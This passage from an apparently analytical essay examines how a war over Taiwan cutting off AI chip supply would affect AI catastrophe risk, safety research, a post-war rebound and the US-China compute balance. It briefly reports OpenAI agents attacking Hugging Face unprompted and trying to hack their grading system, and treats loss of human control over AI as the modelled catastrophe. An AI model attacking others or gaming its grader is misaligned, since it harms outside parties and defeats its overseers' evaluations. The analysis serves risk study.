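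Those reserves are now smaller. For years, AI companies could increase their supply by outbidding phone makers for TSMC's wafers, but on some production lines demand for AI chips is starting to reach TSMC's total capacity. AI uses more than half of the world's working-memory chips. TSMC has run its 3 nm lines at or above their planned output since late 2025, partly by postponing maintenance. If supply were cut off in 2027, the industry would therefore have few chips in stock, little capacity left to take from other buyers, and machines due for maintenance.

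The shortage could reduce the danger in the longer run. Thompson thinks cloud companies won't pay to protect themselves against a war that may never happen, but that lost sales might persuade them to give business to Samsung and Intel. Such moves take years, so orders prompted by the 2026 shortage would do little to protect AI developers before about 2029. Wei expects TSMC's supply to catch up with demand during 2027, while the head of SK Hynix has warned that the memory shortage could last until 2030.

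## Whether a hardware shortage would produce safer AI

A chip cut-off could delay frontier AI by a year or more, but the delay would lead to safer AI only if people learned how to make it safer in the meantime. Existing models would keep running during the delay and could do harm.

### The danger of waiting and the danger of advancing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard is the risk for each month that a model of a given ability is in use, since a model that might act against its developers' intentions gets more chances to do so the longer it runs. Step hazard is the risk of each advance in ability, since nobody yet knows how a stronger model will behave. It depends on how far developers advance, not on how long they take.

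Suppose the models in use carry a disaster hazard of 1% a month, and each of the next four advances carries 5%. If developers make those advances in one year, the total hazard is 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32, and the chance of disaster is 1 − e^(−0.32) = 27%. If they take two years, the hazard from models in use doubles while the hazard from the advances stays the same, so the total rises to 0.44 and the chance of disaster to 36%. Safety researchers would have to cut both hazards by 27% over those two years to match the risk of the one-year path.

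### A company that learns before it builds

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models this trade-off. It follows a frontier company from the point when AI can do all software engineering to the point when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. Catastrophe in the model means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

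The company divides its compute among customers, capability research (making stronger models) and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that makes every later model less dangerous. The hazard at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is how capable the best model is, from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. State hazard is h(F), and step hazard is k(F) times the rate at which F is rising. Both hazards halve each time S grows by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

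In the numerical scenario, a company at full speed uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. It finishes in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of that risk comes in the last three months, when the models are strongest and improving fastest.

A more careful company could do much better. For 12 months it would put all its compute into safety research and make no stronger models, then follow the full-speed path a year late. Its compute would have quadrupled in that year, so repeating the same capability research would take an eighth of its chips instead of half. The rest could go to safety research until the end, in month 30, so the company would serve no customers for two and a half years. The chance of catastrophe would be about 8% if safety research were 69% as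 productive as the scenario assumes, and 2% if it were fully as productive.

The most important inputs are judgments. Gan took five of them from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in August 2026 by the group behind the AI 2027 scenario:

- 18 months at full speed;
- a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed;
- a 40% chance under strict regulation;
- three leading companies;
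- about a year for China to catch up if American development stopped.

The group offered the risk figures as an example and said it was highly uncertain about them. Other estimates are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher said 5% to 10%.

The value of delay depends most on how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured. Gan worked backwards from the 40%, assuming that strict regulation amounts to a 12-month pause at the start, during which the company's compute does not grow. This implies that a month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. If the true figure is less than 57% of that, no plan can keep the monthly hazard below the scenario's limit and finish within 30 months.

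### The same company without new chips

The careful company's plan depends on its compute continuing to grow while it waits and on the freed compute going to safety research. A war would disrupt both.

Gan doesn't model a chip shortage, but the equations can be run with the company's compute frozen from the first month. Research speed in the scenario rises with the square root of compute, so compute that doubles every six months doubles research speed every 12. AI's help with research depends only on how capable it is, so it is the same at each level of capability on both paths. The 18 months of full-speed development therefore take

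(2^1.5 − 1) ÷ (ln 2 / 12) ≈ 32 months

on a frozen stock of chips. That is a delay of about 14 months, and a freeze of 32 months is within the two to four years that AI chip output might need to recover after an invasion.

The table shows the chance of catastrophe by the end of the period. The left column gives Gan's results, and the right column gives results from the same equations with compute frozen. Capability research gets its usual half of the chips, except in the first year of the last row.

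| Safety research | Chips keep growing | Chips frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Produces no useful knowledge | 75% | 91% |
| Gets the usual 5% of compute | 75% | 63% |
| Gets 5%, but its progress depends partly on the amount of compute | 75% | 79% |
| Gets nothing, because the company drops it | 94% | 95% |
| Gets 25%, taken from customers | 46% | 26% |
| Gets all compute for a year, then 5% | 9% | 7% |

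With safety research continuing as usual, the shortage lowers the risk by 12 points, a modest gain for a 14-month delay. The same scenario assumes that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 35 points. The pause helps more because the company waits with a fairly weak and harmless model. A shortage slows every stage, and the last one most, so the company spends 2.8 times as long with its most dangerous models as it would at full speed.

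The third row may be the most worrying. In most versions of the model, safety learning depends on safety research's share of compute. If it depends partly on the amount, a freeze takes away the compute growth that safety research was relying on, and the risk goes up slightly.

The company could also shorten the delay by moving chips from serving customers to capability research, much as developers made customers wait during the 2026 shortage. It would then finish in 23 months, only five months late, with a 77% chance of catastrophe, which is slightly higher than with no shortage.

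Freezing the chip stock does little damage to the careful plan, as the last row shows. Growing compute lets the company finish in 30 months instead of 44 and keep spending heavily on safety once development resumes. But most of the protection comes from the first year, when the company uses all its compute for safety, which it could do with the chips it already has. A war would do more harm by changing how companies choose to use their chips than by freezing their supply.

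These figures show how the assumptions interact, not how likely a catastrophe is. They probably overstate the danger of a shortage in one respect, because state hazard in the model depends only on how capable AI is and not on how many copies run. With frozen chips, about an eighth as much hardware would be running by the end as on the full-speed path, and fewer copies of a dangerous model should do less harm. The calculation also assumes that the cut-off starts just as AI takes over software engineering, which members of the AI Futures Project expect between 2027 and 2030 in their median forecasts.

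### What a chosen slowdown would do with the time

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. "Pacing" now means deliberately limiting how fast AI improves. Reece (2026) quotes the signatories' argument that governments, companies and the public might need a way to gain time to deal with new dangers, improve security and tighten supervision of AI. Earlier that month, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

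The group's August post describes four ways the American government could do this on its own. Gan ran a version of each, adjusted to cause about a year of delay.

| Option | What companies must do | Fall in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Use all compute to serve customers | 12 |
| Compute minimums | Give at least 70% to customers and 25% to published safety research | 59 |
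| Older models for research | Use only models at least nine months old for AI research | 7 |
| Risk limit | Stay below a monthly risk, such as 1%, as judged by outside assessors | 11 |

A one-year pause would lower the risk by 55 points if the freed compute went to safety research, more than four times the reduction if it went to customers. The compute minimums were also the most robust policy in Gan's other versions of the model, lowering the risk by 15 to 71 points. The 11-point reduction from the risk limit depends on how a company responds to it, and the risk would fall by far more if the company did its safety research first.

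All four options restrict how companies use their compute, whereas a chip shortage reduces how much they have. The group's example of compute minimums leaves only 5% of compute for capability research. A company short of chips would be more likely to raise that share, since falling behind its competitors could ruin it.

A deliberate slowdown can also last until developers meet safety standards. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), an early proposal, would have developers stop work when a model fails safety tests and resume only after reaching safety thresholds. A chip shortage would end when factories reopened, whether or not anyone had solved the safety problems.

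The shortage would have some advantages, though. The AI Futures Project spends much of its post on enforcement, because companies have a reason to pass off capability research as safety research and outsiders can't easily tell them apart. Its best answer is to make companies publish their safety work, so that any disguised capability research would help their competitors too. A shortage would keep total compute down without auditors, and it would hit all the companies that buy from Taiwan at once. CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critical forum post, that Anthropic seems to plan to race ahead and then spend its lead on alignment research, but will probably have less than a month of lead. A shortage would help with this problem because a company can wait longer when its competitors have to wait too.

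A shortage would also last much longer than any delay companies have offered. In November 2026, Anthropic promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for capability research in the first 14 days after training it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that continuing this policy would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving towards a cliff in thick fog.

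### How much time would be enough

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable. In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares this to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine" for learning how AI goes wrong. According to Gan's summary, the extra time would be for alignment, testing and interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model.

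He changed his mind partly because a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet. The incident also shows that today's models carry some state hazard, which would continue through a shortage.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think a year or two is not enough to work out, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. They want governments to pause AI research now and use the pause to negotiate a slowdown of many years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and argues for a slower pace and new laws. He has a commercial interest in AI development continuing, and the AI Futures Project has published forecasts of disaster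 that it wants taken seriously. Neither side has measured how fast safety research is progressing.

The disagreement between Amodei and Lifland also applies to a chip cut-off. A 20-month freeze that left AI about 15 months behind its old trend would give researchers roughly the time Amodei is asking for, but much less than Lifland thinks they need.

The date of the war matters too. An early cut-off adds little state hazard, since today's models are much less dangerous than the ones that may follow. In Gan's scenario, a month of waiting at the start removes far more danger than it adds. The benefit shrinks as AI improves, and from about month 16 of 18 an extra month adds more danger than it removes. A war that began then would leave companies running AI they could not yet trust, and what they learned while waiting would not reduce the danger enough to make up for it.

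The AI Futures Project thinks time late in the process is worth more, because more capable AI could help with alignment research. Gan tested a scenario in which AI progress triples the productivity of safety research, but half of what researchers learn early on no longer applies to the strongest models. The best time for a 12-month pause moved from the start to the ninth month, but waiting until then lowered the risk by only another three points. The timing of a pause caused by a war would be a matter of luck, but in Gan's scenario timing matters much less than putting the freed chips into safety research.

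### Which safety work needs chips

Alignment researchers often need to train models. For example, to find out whether a training method makes a model honest, they have to train one model with the method and another without it, test both, and usually repeat this several times. Small models take little compute to train, but some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable ones. The AI Futures Project says that some safety research needs a lot of compute, either for experiments like these or for monitoring models while they work. If one AI system reads everything another does, each additional customer requires chips for both.

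AI companies also hope that AI will do much of the safety research. Lifland calls these plans "nebulous", but if they work, safety research will need inference chips just as automated capability research does, so a shortage would slow both.

Other safety work needs people and access more than chips. Interpretability researchers can study a finished model for years without training a new one. Security staff can protect a company's models from theft, and investigators can reconstruct how an incident happened. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied mainly on access to the company's data and staff. Theory and test design also need very little compute, though someone eventually has to run the tests on a capable model.

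Researchers outside the companies would have a harder time. Many rent chips, and rental prices were already rising in 2026, when production was still growing. They could keep studying models that anyone can download, but even those need expensive hardware to run. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies meet their safety minimum by donating compute to non-profit researchers. Without such a rule, a company that donated compute during a shortage would give up a lot of rental income.

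There is no good measurement of how much safety work depends on compute. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no extra compute, such as what a company learns from watching its models in use. The other half benefits from more compute, but with strongly diminishing returns, so raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 100% speeds up learning only 2.7 times. By the same formula, halving that share would slow learning by only about 15%, and cutting it to zero would halve the speed.

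### Whether companies would cut safety first

The shortage of 2026 gives little idea of what companies would do, because they said little about what happened to safety research.

AI companies short of chips would have a reason to cut long-term alignment research. It brings in no money soon, and the danger it guards against falls mostly on people outside the company. The AI Futures Project worries that even its favourite option, the monthly risk limit, might give companies too little reason to invest in alignment research whose benefits come years later.

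But cutting safety compute would free few chips. If a company with Gan's shares gave all its safety compute to capability research, capability research would get 55% of the chips instead of 50% and go about 5% faster, while the company would lose half its safety learning. Some safety work also protects the business, since customers don't want agents that attack strangers' computers. Companies would probably keep that work, along with basic monitoring of models in use, and make the deepest cuts in long-term research and in compute for outsiders.

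Outside inspectors might notice if a company cut safety research during a shortage. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to its employees', and the White House has urged the whole industry to take similar steps. Amodei wants the law to require them, which would make it harder to cut safety research quietly, unless the government gave inspections lower priority in wartime.

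### Work that needs only time

The best reply to these worries is that much of the work of making AI safer doesn't need new chips. Legislatures have to draft and debate laws, agencies have to hire experts, and courts have to settle what the rules mean. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving giant in *The Lord of the Rings*. A year of slower AI progress would let these institutions catch up a little, even if every safety researcher ran out of compute.

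The reply is strongest if the cut-off comes soon. Today's models carry little state hazard compared with future ones, so almost anything people learn while waiting outweighs the added risk. The reply is weaker once AI does most of the research. Suppose a company in Gan's scenario had no compute for safety research during the whole freeze. It would learn at half speed for 32 months and gain 16 months' worth of safety knowledge, compared with 18 months' worth without a war. It would know less, and it would have run dangerous models for longer.

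Governments could also start some of the institutional work without a delay in AI progress. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments can now build up their ability to regulate AI without slowing innovation much. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* is less sure that AI poses severe risks, but also supports preparing early, partly because a public backlash could lead to badly designed rules such as broad bans on new data centres. Governments that had prepared would make better use of a sudden delay. A war would be a bad time to begin, because ministers and officials would be busy with the fighting and the economic crisis.

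A war over Taiwan would do the most damage to cooperation between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei wants further cooperation on safety. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level probably requires an international agreement, because making superintelligent AI safe will take many years longer than the United States' lead over China. A war that cut off the chip supply might give researchers an extra year or two, but end the negotiations between the two countries over such an agreement, which could have given them ten.

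## Whether AI progress would catch up once chips returned

The extra year or two would be worth less if AI progress then caught up quickly, because developers would go through the most dangerous stages faster than they would have without a war and have less time to test each model. This is the overhang argument, which people usually raise against deliberate pauses.

### Stored chips and stored methods

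A hardware overhang builds up when factories keep making chips during a pause that bars developers from training new models on them. When the pause ends, developers can use all the chips at once. A software overhang builds up when methods keep improving while chips are scarce, and developers apply the better methods to many more chips when supply recovers.

Users of the forum LessWrong argued about hardware overhang in 2020, soon after GPT-3 came out. Some thought that companies could afford training runs a hundred times larger and hadn't tried. One user tested the idea of an overhang on chess and estimated that, with modern software, an ordinary desktop computer from 1994 could have played as well as the world champion. IBM's special-purpose machine didn't beat him until 1997.

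*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists fourteen ways a pause could backfire. In one, AI development stops while hardware and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively once the pause ends. People would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker AI. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until someone can build superintelligence on consumer hardware, and then no government could control it.

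The AI Futures Project sees a smaller version of the problem in its own proposals. Under a full pause, companies would have to leave idle any chips that weren't serving customers. They might also generate training data for later use, and their engineers would keep making models cheaper to run.

The group's most ambitious plan, *AI 2040*, would create a much larger overhang. The United States and China would agree not to let AI rapidly improve itself, but would keep building data centres. In August 2026, on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and security, the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a conflict over Taiwan as an example of what might break the deal. If that happened after a few years, the world might have 10 or 100 times as much compute as at the start of the deal, and a race to superintelligence would go faster. He guesses that ten times the compute would make AI research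 three times as fast, and a hundred times would make it ten times as fast.

Forethought's critique *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* assumes that ten times the compute brings a fivefold speed-up. Compute would be about 100 times higher by 2033, so an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks. By 2040 it might take a day.

Kokotajlo proposes making the new data centres easy to destroy, with each government holding switches that could disable them. As a cruder safeguard, the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada. In a conflict, each side could easily seize the other's data centres, so the owners would probably wreck them first.

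### What a chip cut-off would store

A chip cut-off would prevent most of the hardware overhang, because nobody would make the chips. It would also stop the growth in compute. In Gan's model, that growth lets the careful company repeat its capability research with a smaller share of its chips.

Finished chips could still pile up in warehouses if a blockade closed Taiwan's ports and airports but left the fabs with power and memory. At 2026 growth rates, two months of output equals about a sixth of all installed AI compute. Unpackaged dies from TSMC's Arizona fab could pile up too, and developers would have data centres with power but no chips. These stocks would speed up the first months of recovery, but they would stay fairly small because the fabs probably couldn't run through a long blockade.

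The larger concern is that a war would break an agreement like the one in *AI 2040*. Governments would then have a reason to race and the data centres to do it, and the loss of Taiwan's chips would not matter much at first.

Methods would keep improving during a shortage, though more slowly. Developers would use most of the improvements immediately on the chips they already had, much as modern chess software would have worked on a 1994 desktop. Models would therefore improve during the shortage, leaving less room for a jump afterwards. Only methods that need larger training runs would have to wait for new chips. There may be many of these, since Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the past gains they could explain to changes that help more at larger scale.

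Bostrom's worry about missing the chance to adapt is weaker here too. Companies could still sell their existing models during a shortage, so people would keep adapting to them, though high prices might limit how many could.

### Two years of shortage and three of rebuilding

A simple example shows how hard it would be to catch up. Suppose that without a war, the compute available to developers would triple every year, the quality of their methods would also triple, and each would contribute half of the progress in capability. Call the progress made in one such year a normal year. If C is compute and A is the quality of methods, both starting at 1, total progress in normal years is

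½ log₃ A + ½ log₃ C

Consider an AI system that would arrive three years after the date of the cut-off if there were no war. With the war:

- Compute stays flat for two years, and methods improve at half speed.
- The fabs return over the next three years. They make a third of their last pre-war year's output, then two thirds, then all of it. After that, output triples every year.
- Methods improve at full speed again from the third year.

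Compute tripled in the last year before the war, so that year's output was two thirds of the prewar stock if we ignore chips that wear out. On the same basis, the fabs add 0.22, 0.44 and then 0.67 times the prewar stock a year as they return to one third, two thirds and all of their prewar output.

| End of year | Compute | Methods | Total progress, in normal years | Progress during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
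| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 9 | 1.09 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 27 | 1.73 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 81 | 2.39 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 4.33 | 243 | 3.17 | 0.78 |

The system arrives after about 5.8 years, nearly three years late, and progress at that point is still at 78% of its normal speed. Progress later returns to normal speed but never exceeds it, so developers stay about three years behind.

A rebound would be more likely if every method found during the shortage were useless until chips returned and then paid off within a year. It would also be more likely if governments paid for emergency building, so that the fabs regained their pre-war output in the third year and then increased it fivefold in each of the next two years.

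| Case | System arrives after | Speed of progress when it arrives | Fastest year up to then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 3.0 years | 100% | 100% |
| Gradual return | 5.8 years | 78% | 78% |
| Gradual return, with methods stored during the shortage | 5.8 years | 78% | 109% |
| Emergency building | 4.7 years | 117% | 117% |

Even with emergency building, the system arrives 20 months late. By the fifth year the fabs make 25 times as much computing power as before the war, but progress is only a sixth faster than normal. In the first year after production resumed, the fabs would have to make more than three times as much as in the last year before the war for compute to grow faster than its pre-war rate right away.

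In the gradual case, developers reach the same capability with about a seventh of the compute they would have had without a war, because better methods account for more of the progress. Kokotajlo's guess about how compute affects speed implies that AI systems taking over the research at that point would do it about two and a half times more slowly. Better methods would partly offset this by letting each chip run more copies of the AI. A shortage would therefore tend to slow an intelligence explosion, the opposite of what critics fear from *AI 2040*.

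The example leaves out the possibility that AI would already be doing research during the shortage. In that case, methods could improve much faster than threefold a year and shorten the delay. The example also assumes that peacetime growth would have stayed at threefold, which Europe 2031 doubts. If growth was going to slow anyway, the rebuilt industry would have less to make up and might catch up completely.

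### Whether a faster recovery would be more dangerous

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies how the speed of technological progress affects the risk of a catastrophe that ends or permanently ruins civilization. Like Bostrom's work, it separates state hazard, the risk from living with a technology, from step hazard, the risk from developing the next one. Faster progress lowers state hazard and, if each new experiment carries a fixed risk, leaves step hazard unchanged.

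The newer version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper adds a condition that matters for a rebound. Faster growth makes the transition riskier if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, according to a passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Two labs testing new models at once might be more than twice as dangerous as one, for example because the same safety staff would have to watch both. The new version still concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

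If the risk from developing new models rises with the square of the speed of progress, three normal years without a war add up to 3 units of risk. In the example, the gradual return gives 1.8 units before the system arrives, and emergency building gives 2.6. Even a fairly strong rebound would leave this kind of risk lower than without a war, because progress was so slow during the shortage.

A disruption could raise or lower the risk from existing AI models. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a temporary setback followed by a complete recovery lowers this risk if weaker technology is less dangerous, because people spend the setback with the weaker technology and then continue as they would have. A lasting delay means more time at every level of technology, including the dangerous ones. For this kind of risk alone, a complete catch-up would therefore be better than a lasting delay. It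 would be worse mainly because it would leave less time to work on safety.

Their result is about speeding up all technology at once, though, and a chip shortage would slow AI more than most other technologies. They also argue that richer societies will give up more consumption to be safe. By that reasoning, a war that cost the world a tenth of its output would make governments less willing to pay for AI safety during the recovery, when they would need it most.

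The timing of a rebound also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the first months after someone can build human-level AI, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A shortage followed by a rebound would do the reverse, slowing the years of preparation and then speeding up the last stretch. His advice also rests on how many people die of disease and old age while waiting for medical advances AI might bring, so someone who gives those deaths less weight would mind the early delay less. In the gradual case above, the last stretch is also slower than normal, so the objection applies mainly if governments build very fast.

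### Why chips might return slowly

The example probably makes the recovery look too easy. In it, progress on methods returns to full speed as soon as the first fabs reopen, although developers would then have only about a fifth more compute for experiments. Many chips would also have worn out by then, so some of the early output would go to replacing them. Makers of phones, cars and weapons would be waiting for chips too.

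Private investors would risk a fall in chip prices if Taiwan's fabs survived a blockade and reopened just as expensive replacements elsewhere were finished. A company that expected this would build less. The memory makers would probably again be the most cautious.

Some skills would fade during the shortage. Fab engineers who had left Taiwan would have to relearn how to raise the proportion of working chips on unfamiliar production lines. Chip designers in California could keep working, so the first new chips might be better than the last pre-war ones. But Nvidia would have to redo much of the design work if the fab it planned to use no longer existed.

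### Why rebuilding could overshoot

Governments that had just lived through a chip shortage might pay for fabs themselves rather than wait for investors. If they did so for national security, they would worry less than TSMC does about idle production lines.

ASML could also keep making lithography machines in the Netherlands throughout a war confined to Taiwan. Machines that would have gone to TSMC's Taiwanese fabs could go to Arizona, Texas, South Korea, Japan or Germany. If Taiwan's fabs later restarted, the world would have both their capacity and the capacity built to replace it.

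Regaining the Taiwanese fabs after building replacements is the most plausible way to end up with more chips than before the war, but overtaking the peacetime trend would still be hard. If the replacements were as large as the Taiwanese fabs, capacity would double, which AI chip sales were already doing every nine months before the war. The extra capacity would matter more if peacetime growth had been about to level off.

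The spread of fabs across countries might matter more than their number. *AI 2040* relies on the countries in the chip supply chain agreeing to send all new AI chips to data centres that inspectors can watch. That is easier while one company makes nearly all the chips. If six or seven countries had leading-edge fabs, each built to end its government's dependence on others, any of those countries could refuse to join. Every new fab would still need ASML's machines, so the Dutch government would have more influence over the pace of AI than it has now.

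## Whether the United States or China would be ahead after a war

A developer can slow down to test its models without losing its lead only if no rival is about to overtake it, so a war's effect on safety depends partly on how far ahead the leading country would be afterwards. Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026) argues that if the United States and China were nearly level, companies in both would release models with fewer checks, and governments would hesitate to regulate them for fear of losing. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping distillation, and that talks with China about AI safety would go better with that lead.

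Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it would gain from tighter controls whether or not they improved safety. A Chinese developer with a comfortable lead could, in principle, be just as cautious, but it is less clear whether it would be. Anthropic points out that only 3 of the 13 top Chinese AI developers had published any safety test results as of 2025.

The AI Futures Project puts the current American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese developers rely so much on American models and methods. The group thinks an extra year, used wisely, would reduce the risk substantially. But it thinks American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so theft could erase the lead.

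A war would change these figures. If a chip shortage slowed Chinese developers to a third of their normal speed, catching up that normally takes six months would take them a year and a half. If China's compute kept growing while America's did not, the gap would shrink.

### The chips already in data centres

Chinese companies legally owned about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding Huawei's output for 2026 gives China roughly 3 million by the end of that year. Alternatively, applying China's 10% share of all the AI compute sold since 2022 to the projected world stock of 52 million gives about 5 million. The same method gives the United States, with a 72% share, about 37 million.

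The United States would therefore start with between 7 and 12 times as much compute as China. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that the compute installed in the United States in 2027 will be 6 to 12 times all the compute Chinese firms can use, depending on how strictly Washington enforces its controls.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. These rented chips are the only part of China's compute that the United States and its partners could cut off overnight, and the November 2026 rule has already begun to do so.

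### What each country could still make

The United States would have TSMC's fab in Arizona, Intel's plants and perhaps Samsung's in Texas, but little capacity to package Nvidia's chips before about 2028. If a tenth of the world's 2026 AI chip output survived and went to American developers, they would get about 3 million H100-equivalents a year, though possibly far fewer in the first year.

China's output is smaller but depends less on Taiwan than it did. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million. About 510,000 of Huawei's chips use foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. The other 990,000 use Chinese memory, and three quarters of those use a slower kind instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). On average, these 990,000 chips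 are about half as fast as an H100, so China's own supply chain could provide roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents a year at first.

Memory limits Huawei's AI chip production more than factory capacity does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them. SMIC's best process fits half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last through 2030.

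China's memory makers are expanding quickly, though. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. That forecast assumes peace, with Nvidia's supply also growing.

The next table shows how the balance might change after a cut-off at the end of 2026. It starts with 37 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 4 million in China, and assumes no chips wear out. China's yearly output either stays at 500,000 or doubles every year, reaching 1 million in 2027 and 8 million in 2030.

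| China's output | New chips for the United States | American compute after two years | American compute after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 3 million a year | 8.6 times China's | 8.2 times China's |
| Stays flat | None | 7.4 times | 6.2 times |
| Doubles every year | 3 million a year | 6.1 times | 2.6 times |
| Doubles every year | None | 5.3 times | 1.9 times |

The United States would stay well ahead for two years in every case, because so much of the world's compute is already there. After four years, the result depends mainly on Chinese chip production. Assuming that it doubles every year is generous to China, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. Other Chinese chip designers would add to the total, however.

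Chip wear would help whichever country was making more new chips. If chips lasted only four years, nearly all the pre-war stock would be gone by the end of 2030. In the third row, China would then have about 15 million H100-equivalents and the United States about 12 million. In the fourth row, the United States would have almost nothing. To prevent this, American factories would have to recover within those four years, which is about how long AI chip output might take to recover after an invasion.

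### Tools, materials and power

The American figures may be too high, because factories in the United States buy a lot from China. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China supplies more than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials, and about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips. China also makes about half the world's circuit boards, according to *Chained to China* (2025) by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. The commission expects that losing those boards would shut down much of America's electronics manufacturing. AI companies could outbid most other buyers for the remaining boards, but they can't use a finished chip until someone mounts it in a server.

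Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that comparisons limited to chips, models and cloud computing overstate the US position because they leave out inputs like these. China's weakness is in chipmaking, because its fabs need lithography machines from the Netherlands and Japan, and specialty chemicals from Japan. A war would probably end deliveries and repairs. Existing machines would keep working for a while, but doubling output every year would be much harder without new ones. The two lower rows of the table therefore assume that China had stockpiled tools or learned to make them.

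Electricity is China's clearest advantage. Anthropic lists cheap and abundant energy among the strengths of Chinese developers. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11% measured by electricity use, twice its share measured by computing speed. Its data centres therefore seem to use about twice as much power as the world average for the same work. China has enough electricity to do that, and in a shortage it could keep old, inefficient chips running for longer. But neither country would be short of power for its data centres if it didn't have enough chips to fill them.

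### What China still has to lose

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues, with a lot of uncertainty, that the United States might keep much of its lead even without Taiwan's chips. China has also depended on Taiwan, and a war would almost certainly end American chip sales to China and bring a crackdown on smuggling. Like Breckenfeld, Sosis doubts that China would gain much from capturing TSMC. But Sosis expects Chinese fabs to suffer less than Taiwanese ones, because it would be hard to shut them down without bombing them.

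The first half of this argument is weaker than when Sosis made it, because the United States has already cut off much of what China would lose. Some Chinese designers could still have AI chips made on TSMC's 7 nm process until November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). When the new American rule took effect, TSMC stopped filling their orders at 16 nm and below unless they had an export license. They can still order 28 nm and 40 nm chips, but not with HBM or advanced packaging.

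Beijing was considering a similar break through the proposed ban on Chinese companies using foreign chip factories. Shilov (2026) reported in *China is considering export controls on AI technologies* that the Ministry of Commerce was weighing the ban in July 2026. Regulators were also considering whether to stop Chinese companies from sending training data abroad or letting foreigners download their models, according to The Standard's *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips FT reports*. In September, the Council on Foreign Relations still described the ban on foreign factories as a proposal.

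This separation leaves China with fewer and slower chips now, but it would offset some of that disadvantage in a war. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that if China becomes independent of Taiwan much faster than the United States does, any disruption there, including a natural disaster, would hurt the United States far more. In a 2027 war, the huge American stock of chips would matter more than this difference in dependence, but the difference would matter more in 2029 or 2030 if American packaging plants run late and Chinese memory production grows as planned.

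### AI as a reason for war

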